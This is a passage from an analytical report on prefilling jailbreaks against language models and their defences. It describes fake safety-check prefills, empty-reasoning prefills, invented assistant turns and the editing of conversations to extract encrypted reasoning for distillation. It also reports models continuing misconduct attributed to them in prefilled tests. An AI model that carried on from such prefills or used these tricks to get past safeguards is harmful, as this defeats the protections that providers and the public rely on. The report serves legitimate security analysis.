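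Prefilling the reasoning with a generic opening worked much less well on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The model usually begins its reasoning with a short check on whether the request is allowed, and it still made that check after a generic opening. The researchers bypassed the check either by leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the final answer, or by prefilling the reasoning with a fake check that approved the request.

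| Model | Prefill | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Any of the 23 kinds, in the reasoning | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Any of the 23 kinds, in the answer after empty reasoning | At least 99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Imitation of its safety check | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Best single generic kind | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Any of the 23 kinds | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Imitation of its reasoning about harm | 54.8% |
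| Qwen3-Next Thinking | The same imitation, with reasoning then cut short | 83.8% |

Skipping the reasoning makes a model less capable. GPT-OSS 120B normally solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a math test. When its reasoning was empty, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with most kinds of opening, but by only 4.8 points with the imitation safety check. The harmful answers were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754. An attacker who wants factual information may not need the reasoning.

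Someone with the model's parameters can instead alter them to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues compared harmful answers from these "abliterated" models with those from the original models when prefilled, using GPT-5.2 to judge their quality. GPT-5.2 judged the prefilled answers better in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS 120B, but judged the altered models' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models.

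Most of the requests in the test were for general information rather than help with a difficult technical step, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The success rates therefore measure how often a model gave an answer that looked useful, and may overstate the practical danger.

### Training a model to recover

Developers can train a model to refuse even after its answer has started harmfully, which would let honest users keep prefilling. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse at once. Otherwise, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there, even in the middle of a sentence.

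They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way and included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, so that it would keep its normal behaviour. They again used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Attack on HEx-PHI requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
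| Suffix found using gradients | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Unlike removing prefilling from an API, the training also helped against attacks that don't use prefilling. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model was still vulnerable to an attacker who could fine-tune it on harmful examples.

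None of these prefills was longer than those used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried much longer ones in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens and used the beginning of each as a prefill. They then looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens.

After a 500-token prefill, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused 47.0% to 61.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues considered strongly protected, refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill. These refusal rates don't measure how harmful the other continuations were.

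Long prefills are also harder to use. To supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer, an attacker must already have a good part of the answer or get it from another model. The threat is greatest if a weaker, uncensored model can write the opening and a stronger model can supply the difficult part that follows. By contrast, the short openings in the Claude experiments contained almost no harmful information.

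Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Chat software puts a fixed marker before each of the model's answers, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests right after this marker. Every 100 tokens, their method makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, inserts the marker again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer.

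With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of requests even after 500 prefilled tokens. A second version uses a small classifier to read the model's internal state at the marker, without generating the extra tokens. It stopped nearly all harmful answers in open models after prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

A provider could also use a separate filter. In the 500-token test on Gemma, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 91.0% to 94.9% of harmful prefills but flagged 13.2% of harmless questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Zhang and colleagues report very few false alarms from their classifier. A provider can run either kind of check on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

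Training therefore matters more for open-weight models, and it may still have room to improve. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, and the models resisted prefilling better. The measurements stop at position 128, so they don't show whether this protection would survive a 500-token prefill.

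A provider can stop prefilled jailbreaks on its own API more reliably by removing the prefill feature than by using recovery training, which so far has only made these jailbreaks less effective. Recovery training is still worthwhile because it protects against other attacks.

### Prefilled turns in safety tests

Developers also use prefilling to test whether a model continues misconduct that appears to be its own. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefills and harmful system prompts.

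Anthropic ran a related test on Claude Mythos Preview, using transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 in both prefill conditions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the findings.

Such tests are harder to interpret if a model can tell that someone else wrote the earlier turns. It might then behave well in the test but continue misconduct that it had started itself. Wang and colleagues had models continue transcripts of serious misconduct and then asked whether they had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. The researchers had no transcripts of genuine misconduct by Opus 4.5 for comparison, so some denials may reflect reluctance to accept responsibility for bad behaviour.

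They therefore ran a more controlled test with harmless preferences, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

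Recognising an insertion didn't necessarily help the model resist it. When Wang and colleagues prefilled the start of the visible answer, Opus 4.5 went along with the inserted preference in 28% of cases but afterwards identified the text as foreign. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether the model recognised the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it resisted.

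Some of the apparent recognition came from flaws in the test software. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. A difference in prefill susceptibility between two models, such as the one Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5, could therefore come from how they handle misconduct or from how often they recognise inserted text.

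## The removal of prefilling, and what can still be done without it

Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled answers when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. If a request to that model ends with the start of an answer, the API returns an error instead of a continuation. Andriushchenko and colleagues had published their prefilling attack on Claude in April 2024.

### When prefilling ended

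In the meantime Anthropic had extended the feature. An early version of the prefilling guide by Anthropic promoted it as a "unique ability" that developers had when using Claude. On 15 January 2025, nine months after the attack appeared, the company also allowed prefilling in requests that use tools, as Anthropic recorded in its release notes. (A tool is a function in the developer's program, such as a database search, that the model can ask to run.)

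Anthropic first limited prefilling in February 2025, when it introduced extended thinking with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Requests that used extended thinking couldn't include a prefill, but other requests still could until Opus 4.6.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Claude | Prefilling extended to requests with tools |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefilling rejected |
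| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prefilling rejected |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | Prefilling rejected |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prefilling rejected |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | Prefilling rejected |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Prefilling rejected |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Requests ending in a model turn rejected |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Forced tool choice also rejected |
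| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Forced tool choice also rejected |
| 28 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Forced tool choice also rejected |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Prefilling rejected |

Anthropic mentioned prefilling in only three of these launch notes, for Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5. For developers moving to Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model, an Anthropic migration guide describes the restriction as carried over from Opus 4.6. Haiku, Anthropic's line for fast, high-volume work, lost prefilling last, eight months after Opus.

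Google's change in July 2026 had the same effect, because developers gave Gemini an opening by ending the request with an unfinished model turn. OpenAI's chat interface accepts an assistant message in that position, but the model treats it as a complete message and starts a new one. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral still let developers mark the last assistant message as a prefix for the model to continue.

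### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic came closest to giving a security reason for removing prefilling. It presents the removal as part of an API change and adds that prefilling "was a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It doesn't say that it removed the feature for that reason, but it lists the change among its main safety findings.

Anthropic gave developers a different explanation. Its *Prompting best practices* says models now follow instructions well enough that prefilling is no longer needed for most of its former uses. That guide doesn't mention misuse, and the migration guide for Opus 5 gives no reason.

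The timing fits both explanations. Structured outputs, which make an answer follow a format set by the developer, are the main replacement for prefilling. Anthropic launched them in beta in November 2025 and made them generally available on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had removed prefilling much earlier, many programs would have had no equally reliable way to get JSON. But a better feature doesn't explain why the API had to reject the old one, since Anthropic could have left prefilling in place for developers who still wanted it.

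Anthropic may have removed prefilling for an engineering reason, since it fits awkwardly with reasoning. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to reason before it answers and for how long. But Anthropic explains that requests to Opus 4.6 and 4.7 ran without thinking unless the developer asked for it, and the same was true of Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have kept its earlier rule and accepted prefills in requests without thinking. The engineering explanation is stronger for Fable 5, which always has thinking turned on.

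Misuse was therefore probably one reason for the removal, but the 2024 paper is unlikely to have been the immediate cause. After the paper appeared, Anthropic extended prefilling to tools and released several more models that accepted prefills, ending with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The company may have considered the feature too useful to remove without a replacement, or may have relied on training and filters in the meantime. It hasn't explained the delay.

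### What honest developers use instead

Anthropic recommends a different substitute for each common use of prefilling:

| Earlier use of prefilling | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Getting JSON or another fixed format | A plain request for the format, or structured outputs |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the valid labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with any leftover introduction removed afterwards |
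| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user's message |
| Resuming an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks for the rest, or a fresh attempt |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages or supplied through tools |

For JSON, structured outputs work better than prefilling because they control the format of the whole answer. A prefilled brace sets only the first character, and the model can still leave out a field or add a comment at the end.

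The other substitutes are less exact. A model that continues a prefill starts at the exact character where the text stops. If a user message quotes the interrupted answer instead, the model writes a new message, which may repeat a sentence or change the formatting. A model told to skip the introduction sometimes writes one anyway, so Anthropic suggests removing it afterward.

Unnecessary refusals are the most awkward case, because honest developers used prefilling the same way jailbreakers did. When a model refused a harmless request, a developer could write the first words of a helpful answer, and the model would usually continue from there. Anthropic says newer models make fewer such mistakes, and in its tests Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unnecessary refusals among the Claude models it compared. Developers who still get refusals for legitimate work can rephrase the request, but they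 can no longer write the start of the model's answer.

Starting with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, some Claude models accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, so developers can now place an instruction just before the model replies. An attacker with API access can do the same. Like any instruction, these messages influence the model's first words but don't determine them.

### What the attacker lost

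In the previous section's example, a model trained only to open with a refusal began with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, but prefilling "Sure" succeeded 90% of the time. Suppose the attacker can no longer prefill and instead tells the model to start with "Sure". If the instruction multiplies the odds of that word by 100, its probability rises from 0.1% to 9.1%, and the attack succeeds in about 8% of attempts. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57%. Without prefilling, the attacker needs more attempts, a more persuasive prompt or both.

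This estimate favors the attacker, since a model that writes "Sure" when told to may still refuse in the next sentence. It also shows which models gain most from the removal. A model trained to recover after a bad opening gave a harmful answer only 5% of the time after "Sure", so removing prefilling can lower the attack's success rate by at most five percentage points.

The 2024 experiments suggest that removing prefilling earlier would have blocked the best attack Andriushchenko and colleagues had against Claude 3 Opus, on which their other methods failed. Attackers targeting Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have needed only a different prompt, since a suffix developed on GPT-4 worked almost as well on that model as a prefill.

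Nobody outside Anthropic can make the same comparison on Opus 4.6, because half of the test requires prefilling and the public API rejects prefilled requests. The model can still continue a prefill, and Anthropic's own testers kept access to that ability. The testers use an auditor, a second model that plays the user, writes system prompts and makes up the results of tool calls. Anthropic let this auditor prefill Opus 4.6 because this made it slightly easier to get the model to describe itself.

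Anthropic told the model that scored these conversations not to count behaviour after a prefill towards many of its measures, since a real user couldn't produce it. That is reasonable for estimating the risk from the public API, but it means the published scores don't show how Opus 4.6 would behave if someone could prefill it, for example after stealing its parameters.

Franco's tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed that some attacks still work on models that reject prefills. These attacks succeeded far less often than the 2024 prefilling attacks, but the requests, judges and models all differ, so the difference in success rates can't be attributed entirely to the removal of prefilling.

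### Invented assistant turns

An API request normally contains the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier answers, which a developer can edit or invent. Anthropic blocks an unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation but still accepts assistant messages elsewhere. An attacker can therefore invent a history in which the model has already helped with a harmful task, then add a new user message asking it to continue.

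Anthropic calls this a full-turn prefill, and it calls the kind the API now rejects a partial-turn prefill, which it considers more powerful. With a partial-turn prefill, the model is already partway through its answer and has to break off to refuse. After an invented turn, the model starts a new answer, so it gets another chance to refuse at the point where safety training has the most effect. Zhang and colleagues' defence relied on the same fact by reinserting the start-of-answer marker.

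An invented turn also takes more work than a partial-turn prefill, which may need only a few harmless words. The attacker has to write a convincing example of the model cooperating or get one from another model.

Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to invented turns, though slightly less so than Opus 4.5. Anthropic based this on about 2,400 test investigations per model, with three runs of each of roughly 770 scenarios. After the auditor had inserted harmful turns in the target's voice, a scoring model rated how concerning the target's behaviour was. The average of these ratings combines how often a model misbehaved with how badly. A model that gave detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score similarly to one that always helped to ruin a friend's birthday party. The scores therefore can't be read as attack success rates or compared with the 2024 figures.

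Another of Anthropic's tests gives indirect evidence about conversation histories that a model didn't write. The company looked for conversations in which a user gradually persuaded Claude to do something it would have refused at the start. During the last week of January 2026, when both models were in use, this happened less often with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

Anthropic then took conversations that had gone wrong with two other models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and had each Opus model write the reply five times. Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5. Its advantage may depend on writing the earlier turns itself, because a model that resists from the start never produces the bad turns that lead to later ones. The test can't establish this, since Anthropic chose conversations that had already gone wrong and hadn't fully checked its automatic scoring.

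Later models didn't improve steadily. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models, and more willing to continue misconduct that it had supposedly begun on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found this tendency, which Anthropic considered neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

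Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview check a draft of the Mythos 5 safety findings against internal discussions, and published the resulting review. The review lists prefill susceptibility among the ways Mythos 5 had become worse. It says Anthropic had expected some of these setbacks as side effects of improvements elsewhere, but doesn't identify which. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but a little too positive.

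Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has the same parameters with extra safeguards, including classifiers that check both the request and the answer as the model writes it. The classifiers can stop a harmful answer however it began, but the new ones cover only certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology. In a limited test, Fable 5 was generally harder to misuse than Anthropic's other recent public models.

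An API could reject invented turns by signing each answer and accepting only signed ones. That would break many legitimate programs that shorten old answers, move conversations between models or include sample answers to guide the model. Anthropic has since added checks to the reasoning that Claude returns, but they don't catch an invented answer sent without reasoning.

### Structured outputs and forced tool choice

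Structured outputs also give a developer some control over the opening words. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields the answer must contain and the values each may take. At each step, the software excludes any token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. If a schema allowed only "Sure" at some position, the software would remove "Sorry" and "Well" from the three-token example, and "Sure" would have a probability of 100%.

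A field with only one permitted value can thus put words of the developer's choosing into an answer, and the model continues from them. This resembles prefilling, but the words sit inside a data format, so they may influence the model less than an ordinary sentence would. On models that always have thinking on, any reasoning also comes before the structured answer and may already have ended in a decision to refuse. Anthropic recommends structured outputs as a replacement for prefilling but does not discuss this possible misuse.

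Forced tool choice also controls how an answer begins. Normally the model decides whether to call a tool or reply in text. If the developer sets tool choice to "any", the model has to call one of the available tools, and if they set it to "tool", it has to call the one they name. Its answer then has to start with a tool call, so it can't open with a refusal in ordinary text. It can still write a refusal in the tool's input, or send something useless.

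Anthropic withdrew both settings from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and from Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 later that month. Requests that use them now return an error. The "auto" setting, which lets the model decide whether to call a tool, and "none", which prevents tool calls, still work. Anthropic doesn't list forced tool choice among the settings that can fail on Haiku 5.5, which came out in October.

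Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* suggests two replacements for forced tool choice. Strict tool use makes the information sent to a tool follow the required format, and developers can instruct the model when to call the tool. Together these can do most of what forced tool choice did, but they don't guarantee that the model will make the call. A program that depends on that guarantee now needs a way to handle a text reply.

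Anthropic gives no reason for withdrawing forced tool choice. Always-on thinking could explain it, because a response that may start with reasoning can't always start with a tool call, but this doesn't clearly fit every model. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but it was in Fable 5 too, and Anthropic didn't report the restriction when it launched that model. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects forced tool choice, even though developers can turn off the reasoning at the start of its responses.

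Security doesn't explain the change much better, because an attacker can still restrict the form of an answer with structured outputs, which Anthropic offers as an alternative to forced tool choice. Withdrawing forced tool choice may still have closed a way around refusals, but Anthropic hasn't published data on how often attackers used it or how often it worked.

### Older Claude models and open weights

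Anthropic blocks prefilling model by model, so the launch of Opus 4.6 did nothing to protect models already in use. On the day it came out, nine older Claude models were still available through Anthropic's API, and prefilling still worked on them. Anthropic retired most of them over the following months:

| Older model | Retired from Anthropic's API | Time open after 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
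| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | 14 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 74 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | 130 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 181 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 298 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | No date announced by 9 November 2026 | Still open |

Anthropic never blocked prefilling on any of the seven Claude models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2024. It retired Claude Instant in November 2024, Claude 2.0, 2.1 and 3 Sonnet in July 2025, 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 3 Opus in January 2026. It retired the last, Claude 3 Haiku, in April 2026, two years after the attack became public and more than two months after Opus 4.6 began rejecting prefills.

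Some models remain accessible after Anthropic retires them from its own API. Haiku 3.5 remained available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and researchers can apply for continued access to several retired models.

Anthropic blocked prefilling only on new models, so programs that relied on it still worked on the older ones, and developers could rewrite their code when they upgraded. Attackers could also keep prefilling the older models, though these were less capable than the newest ones. By December 2026, the two older models with no retirement date were about a year old.

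An attacker can also prefill an older Claude model that still allows it to get a harmful answer, then give that answer to a newer model as an invented earlier turn. An open-weight model can also write the harmful answer, and nobody can retire a downloaded model or stop people from prefilling it. Blocking prefilling on Claude or Gemini therefore matters mainly for harmful tasks that open-weight models can't yet do well.

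## Locked reasoning blocks and the defence against distillation

Claude's API still accepts conversations that a developer has edited or invented, but since September 2026 Anthropic has restricted what a developer can do with Claude's hidden reasoning in an edited conversation. The company said it wants to stop rivals from collecting the reasoning to train their own models.

### Why developers send reasoning back

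With a reasoning model, the conversation history in each API request usually includes the reasoning behind earlier answers. Suppose a developer asks Claude to find out why a login test fails. Claude reasons about likely causes, asks the developer's program to open a file, and waits for the program to return it. If the next request contained only the file and the visible text, Claude would have to work out again why it wanted that file. So the program also sends back Claude's thinking block. Anthropic's *Thinking* requires this while a tool call is in progress and recommends it at other times.

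This arrangement passes the reasoning through the customer's computer, where the customer could read it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Since Claude 4, the API has returned a summary written by a different model and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called the signature. Newer Claude models leave out the summary unless the developer asks for it. When the customer sends the block back, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature to recover the reasoning and confirm that Claude wrote it.

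Google uses encrypted "thought signatures" in much the same way. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* tells developers to return them exactly as received. If one is missing during a tool call, the API rejects the request. In ordinary chat it accepts the request, but the model reasons less well. A conversation brought in from another model has no valid signature, so Google publishes a placeholder that developers can send instead. These rules keep Gemini's reasoning intact from one request to the next, but they don't stop a developer from editing the messages around it.

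OpenAI's equivalent is the encrypted reasoning item. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, under way by early July, to extract this protected reasoning. The operators manipulated interactions with the model rather than breaking the encryption.

They could do so because encryption hides the reasoning from the customer but not from the model, which has to read it to continue. If someone can get the model to repeat what it has read, the reasoning comes out as ordinary text. Anthropic had the same problem. Its help article *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside a thinking block by editing the conversation before it.

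### How preserved thinking works

Preserved thinking is Anthropic's name for its rules on when Claude can use a returned thinking block. The main rule is a prefix check. For each block, the API checks whether the system prompt, tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block.

For example, Claude might reason before answering each of two questions in a conversation. If the developer then edits the second question, the first thinking block still passes, because nothing before it has changed, but the second fails. If the developer edits the system prompt or the list of tools, both fail. Adding a third question at the end affects neither.

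By default, if a block fails the check, the API returns an error, and resending the request returns the same error. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, developers can instead tell the API to drop the failed block and every thinking block after it. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

Another rule limits which models can read a block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said that only the same model or a newer one could read that model's reasoning. That soon stopped being true. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 but can't read its blocks, and Sonnet 5.5 is newer than Opus 5.5 but can't read its blocks either. Among the recent models, reasoning mostly passes from less capable models to more capable ones. This fits Anthropic's stated purpose of keeping an advanced model's reasoning away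 from models with weaker safeguards.

Some blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, adds that the API can also ignore blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing. When a block comes from the wrong model or account, the API drops it and answers the request without returning an error.

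### The rollout from August to November 2026

Anthropic set midnight UTC at the start of 31 August 2026 as the dividing line between old and new accounts. It then introduced the rules as it launched each model:

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check | Blocks limited to their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Created on or after 31 August | No |
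| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August | No |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August | Yes |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August | Yes |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |

It is unclear whether the prefix check applies to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched alongside Fable 5.1 for approved customers. The migration guide from early September exempts the model, but the December documentation lists it among those with preserved thinking.

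On older accounts, the API at first recorded failed checks without acting on them. From 14 September, developers could have Anthropic report these failures in API responses, which let them find the edits their own software was making before Anthropic enforced the check on their accounts. The company had already announced that it would enforce the check for every account on future models, and it did so with Fable 5.2.

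Enforcement was also uneven across resellers. In September, OpenRouter told developers in a guide that the check was largely not enforced on requests through its gateway. By November, it had updated the guide to say that enforcement depended on which provider handled the request.

### A restriction with a stated reason

Anthropic describes the technique it wanted to block as "a common and publicly documented technique for industrial-scale illicit distillation". It says it began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse of this kind there. It says the account limit also protects privacy, because thinking blocks can contain private information that someone who shares a transcript can't see.

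That is a much fuller explanation than OpenAI has given for withholding log probabilities from reasoning models, or Anthropic for withdrawing forced tool choice. The design also fits the explanation closely. The prefix check applies only to thinking blocks, so a developer who removes them can still edit the conversation freely. If Anthropic had wanted to stop people from tampering with Claude's history in general, it would have made a broader rule.

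Anthropic may have had other motives. An unchanged history lets the API reuse work it has already done on a prompt, which saves money for both the company and its customers. The help article gives no figure for how much reasoning had leaked through edited conversations, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was.

### What the labs have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic considered Alibaba's alleged campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest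 distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of fake accounts at 25,000.

A much larger figure followed in September. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a story in The Hacker News, describes a single Alibaba operation that targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
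|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap. The June figure averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which is modest for automated API use, so a per-account usage limit would have caught little of this activity.

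Other providers have reported similar attempts. Google found a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of summaries. Google's systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning, according to SecurityBrief Asia. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

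Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account details and information from other companies, but it didn't publish the underlying records. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rejected the accusation against Alibaba, calling distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company has the right to use the outputs, but this doesn't settle whether the accused companies did what it alleges.

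In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The document names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It dates DeepSeek's use of several American models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025.

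### What log probabilities and reasoning add

In distillation, the model that supplies the data is the teacher and the one in training is the student. When a distiller has only text, training raises the student's probability for each token that the teacher chose. With log probabilities, the student can learn from the alternatives too. If the teacher gives token $i$ probability $P_i$ and the student gives it $Q_i$, training minimises

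$$L = -\sum_i P_i \log Q_i$$

In the three-token example, a single answer that opens with "Sorry" shows the student only which token was chosen, while the probabilities also show that "Sure" was 2.7 times as likely as "Well".

But a student can learn the same thing from text alone, only more slowly. A teacher that samples at temperature 1, without truncation, picks each token $i$ with probability $P_i$, so over many samples the average loss from text alone equals $L$. Log probabilities make the training data less noisy without changing what the student is learning. Estimating the 11.4% for "Sure" to within 10% would take about 780 samples, but a distiller doesn't need such precision at any one position, because the noise averages out over millions of examples. Log probabilities are also awkward to use when the teacher and student split text into different tokens.

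A student model can learn things from reasoning that it can't learn from repeated short answers. One of Anthropic's examples is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. The answer, 21, teaches the student little by itself, but Claude's reasoning contains the three divisions that lead to it, and the same method works for any pair of numbers. On harder problems, the reasoning may also include checks and abandoned attempts that a polished answer leaves out.

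Claude's visible answer to that question also explains the method, so hiding the reasoning doesn't hide everything useful in it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers, which provides a training signal without any reasoning text. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, where the model's visible actions show much of how it works.

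None of these companies could have used Claude's log probabilities, because the API has never returned them. The US agencies also report that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K2 model on data from GPT-4o, which has no hidden reasoning. The companies evidently found visible text valuable enough to collect on a huge scale. Their doing so doesn't show how good a student model could become from text alone, since they also had their own data and methods. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that the visible answers had left something out.

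Withholding log probabilities is therefore a weak defence against distillation, and hiding the reasoning takes away more.

### What the lock stops

Preserved thinking prevents the trick that Anthropic described. A distiller can no longer place a thinking block in an altered conversation, or give it to an older model that might be easier to persuade. The account limit also reduces the value of stolen or purchased transcripts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the purchase of other people's conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. A buyer of Sonnet 5.5 transcripts still gets every visible word but cannot use the encrypted reasoning in their own account.

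Older accounts were an obvious gap, because a distiller with an account from before 31 August could still edit conversations. ClawBeat's summary mentions stolen API keys, many of which presumably belonged to established customers. Fable 5.2 closed the gap, but it remains on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Other providers may have gaps too. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that had let researchers move reasoning between models.

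The prefix check also doesn't block a new message at the end of an unchanged conversation. If that message asks for the hidden reasoning, Anthropic has to rely on Claude or a filter to refuse. Several recent models have a separate refusal category for such requests.

The largest gap in this defence is the visible answer, which Anthropic can't withhold from a paying customer. Generating 29 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $725,000 at Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million output tokens. Customers also pay for hidden reasoning tokens they can't read, and 3,000 of those per answer would raise the bill to $2.9 million, still a small sum for a company the size of Alibaba.

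To protect visible answers, a provider has to recognise distillers by their behaviour. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is worth less. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic took a more open approach with Fable 5 in June, indicating that users would be able to see its interventions against distillation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

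### What the lock costs developers

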